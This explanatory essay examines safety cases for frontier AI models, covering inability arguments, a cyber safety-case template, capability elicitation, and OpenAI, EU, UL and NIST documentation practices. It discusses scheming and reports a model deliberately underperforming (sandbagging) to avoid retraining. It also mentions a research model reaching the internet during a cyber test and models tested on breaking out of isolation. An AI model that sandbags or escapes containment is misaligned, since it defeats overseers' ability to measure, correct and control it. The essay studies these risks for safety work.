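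Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, support this last point with the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks people accept. He thought that engineers in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of making that decision themselves, while using terms such as "safety case" for weaker procedures.

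Part of this criticism applies to UL 4600, which lets a robot maker choose its own injury limit. Khlaaf still cites the standard as an example of the right method. The robot maker must at least state where and how the robot will work, so an assessor can judge the limit against a known use.

### Assuring applications or ruling out severe harms

One response to Khlaaf's argument is to accept it and assure each application separately, as Khlaaf recommends. Developers would define an operational design domain for each application and follow the rules of the sector where people use it. Uses that can do little harm would get lighter treatment. UL 3115 certificates already cover specific AI products. The pharmacy could write a safety case for its assistant, and an assessor could find gaps in it.

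But the pharmacy depends on a model it cannot examine. If the developer replaces the model, the 3,000 checked answers are evidence about a model the pharmacy no longer uses. A contract could keep the pharmacy on the same version, at least for a time. Criminals will not submit their applications for assessment. OpenAI's July incident involved a research model that the company did not plan to release, so there was no customer application to assess.

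Khlaaf could answer that a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment is a defined use. The model was not supposed to reach the internet, and OpenAI failed to enforce this limit. That seems right, and it means developers need safety cases for their own training and tests. But this argument does not help much with a general chatbot, because its users decide what it is for.

The other reply is to argue only about particular severe harms, without specifying how the model will be used. A toy robot that weighs 200 grams cannot break a person's leg by rolling into it, and its maker can argue this without listing every place where children will play with it. Similarly, a developer might argue that a model cannot help a beginner attack a power station, whatever the beginner types. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketch such an argument for a widely available model.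 They divide the safety claim into capability "red lines" and ask for evidence that the model crosses none of them.

This answers Khlaaf's objection only for the listed harms. A model could cross none of the red lines and still tell a pharmacy customer to take a fatal dose. The two replies therefore work best together: the developer makes the argument about severe harms, and the pharmacy makes the argument about its own assistant.

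### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues set out the standard steps of an "inability argument" in *Safety Cases*. The argument's top claim is that a model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. By November, developers were relying mainly on such arguments to suggest that their models could not cause a catastrophe, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni and colleagues, 2024).

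Inability is attractive because it avoids a difficult question about the model's aims. Balesni and colleagues consider models that scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend. The risk from scheming has two parts:

probability of harm from scheming = probability that the model schemes × probability of harm if it does

If the second probability is close to zero, the developer doesn't need to know the first.

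Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply an inability argument to cyberattacks, mainly by people misusing the model. Simplified, it looks like this:

- Top claim: Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Claim: It creates no unacceptable risk of known kinds of attack.
    - Claim: It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
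      - Claim: Non-experts with the model score below apprentices on test exercises. Evidence: an experiment with people.
      - Claim: The model also scores below apprentices when it works alone. Evidence: automated tests.
      - Claim: The testers drew out the model's full ability. Evidence: records of their methods, checked by outsiders.
  - Claim: It creates no unacceptable risk of new kinds of attack. Evidence: monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency plan.

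The exercises are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Software can mark the answers. Goemans and colleagues do not specify scores, so suppose there are 100 exercises and that, using only internet search, non-experts solve 12 on average and apprentices solve 40. Non-experts with the model solve 18, and the model alone solves 22. Both results are well below 40, so the developer concludes that the model does not raise non-experts to the level of apprentices.

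An assessor could question several steps between these scores and the top claim. The exercises have to resemble work on real infrastructure, and the volunteers have to be about as skilled and determined as real attackers. The developer also has to choose the easiest dangerous scenarios, so that failure in them makes success in harder ones unlikely. Goemans and colleagues warn that a company eager to release a model may be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly on.

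New kinds of attack are harder to cover because nobody can write tests for them in advance. The developer has to notice such an attack in time and be willing to lose money by withdrawing the model. Goemans and colleagues also avoid a numerical limit on risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably for these models.

### How the tests can mislead

Testers may draw out too little of a model's ability. Suppose the model always solves 15 of the 100 exercises and has an 8% chance of solving each of the other 85. With one attempt at each, it solves about 22. An attacker could let it try ten times, and if the attempts are independent, it would solve:

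15 + 85 × (1 − 0.92^10) ≈ 63

The same model would then be far above the apprentices' 40. Failed attempts against a real power station might alert its staff, but an attacker can look for flaws in a copy of the software without anyone noticing.

When testers assess the risk from skilled attackers, Goemans and colleagues want them to improve their instructions to the model, give it tools and train it on examples of success until more effort brings little improvement. A government's hackers may still have better training examples than the testers do. The developer can allow for this by setting a lower limit, for example 30 exercises instead of 40.

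A model may also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models of November 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of this. A month later Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on multiplication problems after reading that it would be trained to remove the ability if it scored high. If a model recognised half of the 100 exercises as tests and deliberately failed them, a score of 22 would mean it could solve about 44.

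Sandbagging also weakens the developer's case for ignoring whether the model schemes, because a scheming model is the most likely to fake a low score. Training a model on correct solutions makes it harder for it to hide an ability, though this may fail if the solutions don't suit the way the model works. Testers can also make exercises look more like ordinary work. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI replays records of its staff's programming sessions to study how a model behaves, although this doesn't measure the limits of the model's ability.

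People may give a model new tools after it is tested, so Clymer and colleagues' standard argument includes the claim that the model will remain incapable even if it learns or people modify it during the period the safety case covers. That is hard to guarantee when customers can connect a model to browsers, databases and other copies of itself. For example, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a test of one agent would be a poor guide to what that many could do together.

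The developer can repeat the tests when better tools appear and cut off access if the model crosses the limit. It cannot cut off access once people have downloaded the weights, so the safety case for a model released that way would have to allow for tools that nobody has built yet.

### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

Even a sound inability argument stops working when models become capable enough. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI reached a similar point with cyberattacks. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model.

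By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have these capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The inability argument for cyberattacks therefore fails for Astra. To justify releasing it, OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards will prevent serious harm, which requires testing them against people trying to get around them.

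Interest in safety cases has been spreading since 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic that year, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies. The International AI Safety Report, written for governments, drew on the same 2024 proposals.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but too little of its method. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and flight tests are only part of the evidence. Most proposals for AI safety cases start with a finished model. Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider dangers earlier, for example by changing how they train a model so that it learns less about making weapons.

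They also criticise the cyber template for giving evidence for its claim about new attacks without an argument to connect the two. If developers write a safety case only to confirm a release decision, the result may be "paper safety", which is close to Leveson's objection. Capability tests are still useful despite this criticism, because a failed test can stop a release even if a passed one proves less than the developer hoped.

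OpenAI has since proposed extending the idea to training. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. The company had halted some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, or safety cases, before continuing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on any leading model. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it was still working towards, and acknowledged that complications at each new level of capability make them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

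On 18 November the company described its safeguards for each stage, from training to release, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is too weak. The main safeguards change from stage to stage, as 日本時事新聞 describes:

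| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet and company code | Training it to behave as intended, software that blocks dangerous actions, monitoring |
| Release | The public and other organisations use it | Training it to behave as intended, blocking software, investigation of misuse |

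This division partly supplies the operational design domain that a general-purpose model lacks. In research, the model must stay inside a network boundary, and engineers can test whether it does. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. An assessor could examine these claims much as they would the delivery robot's braking.

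The domain becomes much wider when staff start using the model for real work, and wider still at release. OpenAI then relies more on the model behaving as intended, although it says that in research this alone cannot yet prevent harm. Before internal use, OpenAI tests the model for specific failures, such as attempts to get around security restrictions. A safety case for internal use needs convincing evidence that a model that behaves well in those tests will still do so when it has access to the company's messages and code.

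### What European rules ask developers to document

OpenAI is working towards safety cases voluntarily, but the European Union's AI Act already requires developers to document some of the same things. Most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system that others can build with it, its design and how they trained it. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also describe their evaluation methods and results, and any tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

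A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets these providers show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter write a general safety framework and a report on each model. In each report, they explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. For the cyber argument, one such condition might be a new tool that lets the model solve more than 40 exercises. Such a condition is similar to a safety performance indicator in UL 4600.

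OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit these rules and a California law. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. The framework also covers security, incident response and advice from outside experts.

Signatories of the code send their model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, whereas under the SELF DRIVE bill American carmakers would hand over a safety case only on request. But the AI Office, like an assessor using UL 4600, has no general numerical limit for judging the developer's argument. The duty to record intended tasks also does little to answer Khlaaf's objection, since a developer can write "answering questions and writing code", which is too broad a use to assess.

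### What UL and NIST have proposed

UL told NIST in 2021 that developers could write a "privacy case" or a "fairness case" alongside the safety case. In its fairness case, the pharmacy might claim that its assistant gives wrong answers no more often in Spanish than in English, and cite pharmacists' checks in both languages as evidence. An assessor could examine this claim because it concerns a particular service and a measurable difference.

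UL also described a mark for companies that let an outsider evaluate whether their algorithm process is reproducible. Reproducibility makes other evidence easier to check, but a reproducible model can still give dangerous answers. UL thought some distrust of AI could be useful. For example, it suggested that experienced doctors confirm an AI's treatment plan for a life-threatening condition.

NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) proposes common templates for public documentation of AI models and the datasets that developers use to build and test them. Developers currently use many inconsistent formats, so the pharmacy would struggle to compare two models' documents. NIST asked reviewers how the templates should include information about testing. It also noted that publishing test results can help a buyer choose a suitable model but can also help someone misuse one.

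The outline is an early step towards a voluntary standard. NIST plans to send a full draft to the American committee that takes part in international work on AI standards. If the international body accepts the project, its members will decide what the final text requires, and NIST will have no special influence over it.

NIST left out documentation of whole AI systems (models plus the software around them) because it considered the subject too little studied to standardise yet. The pharmacy could therefore learn about the model it buys from completed templates, but it would have no NIST template for describing the assistant it builds. Even a complete set of model documents would not include, for example, the fact that the code for low body weights reads "31 lb" as 31 kg, or that no pharmacist is on duty after midnight.
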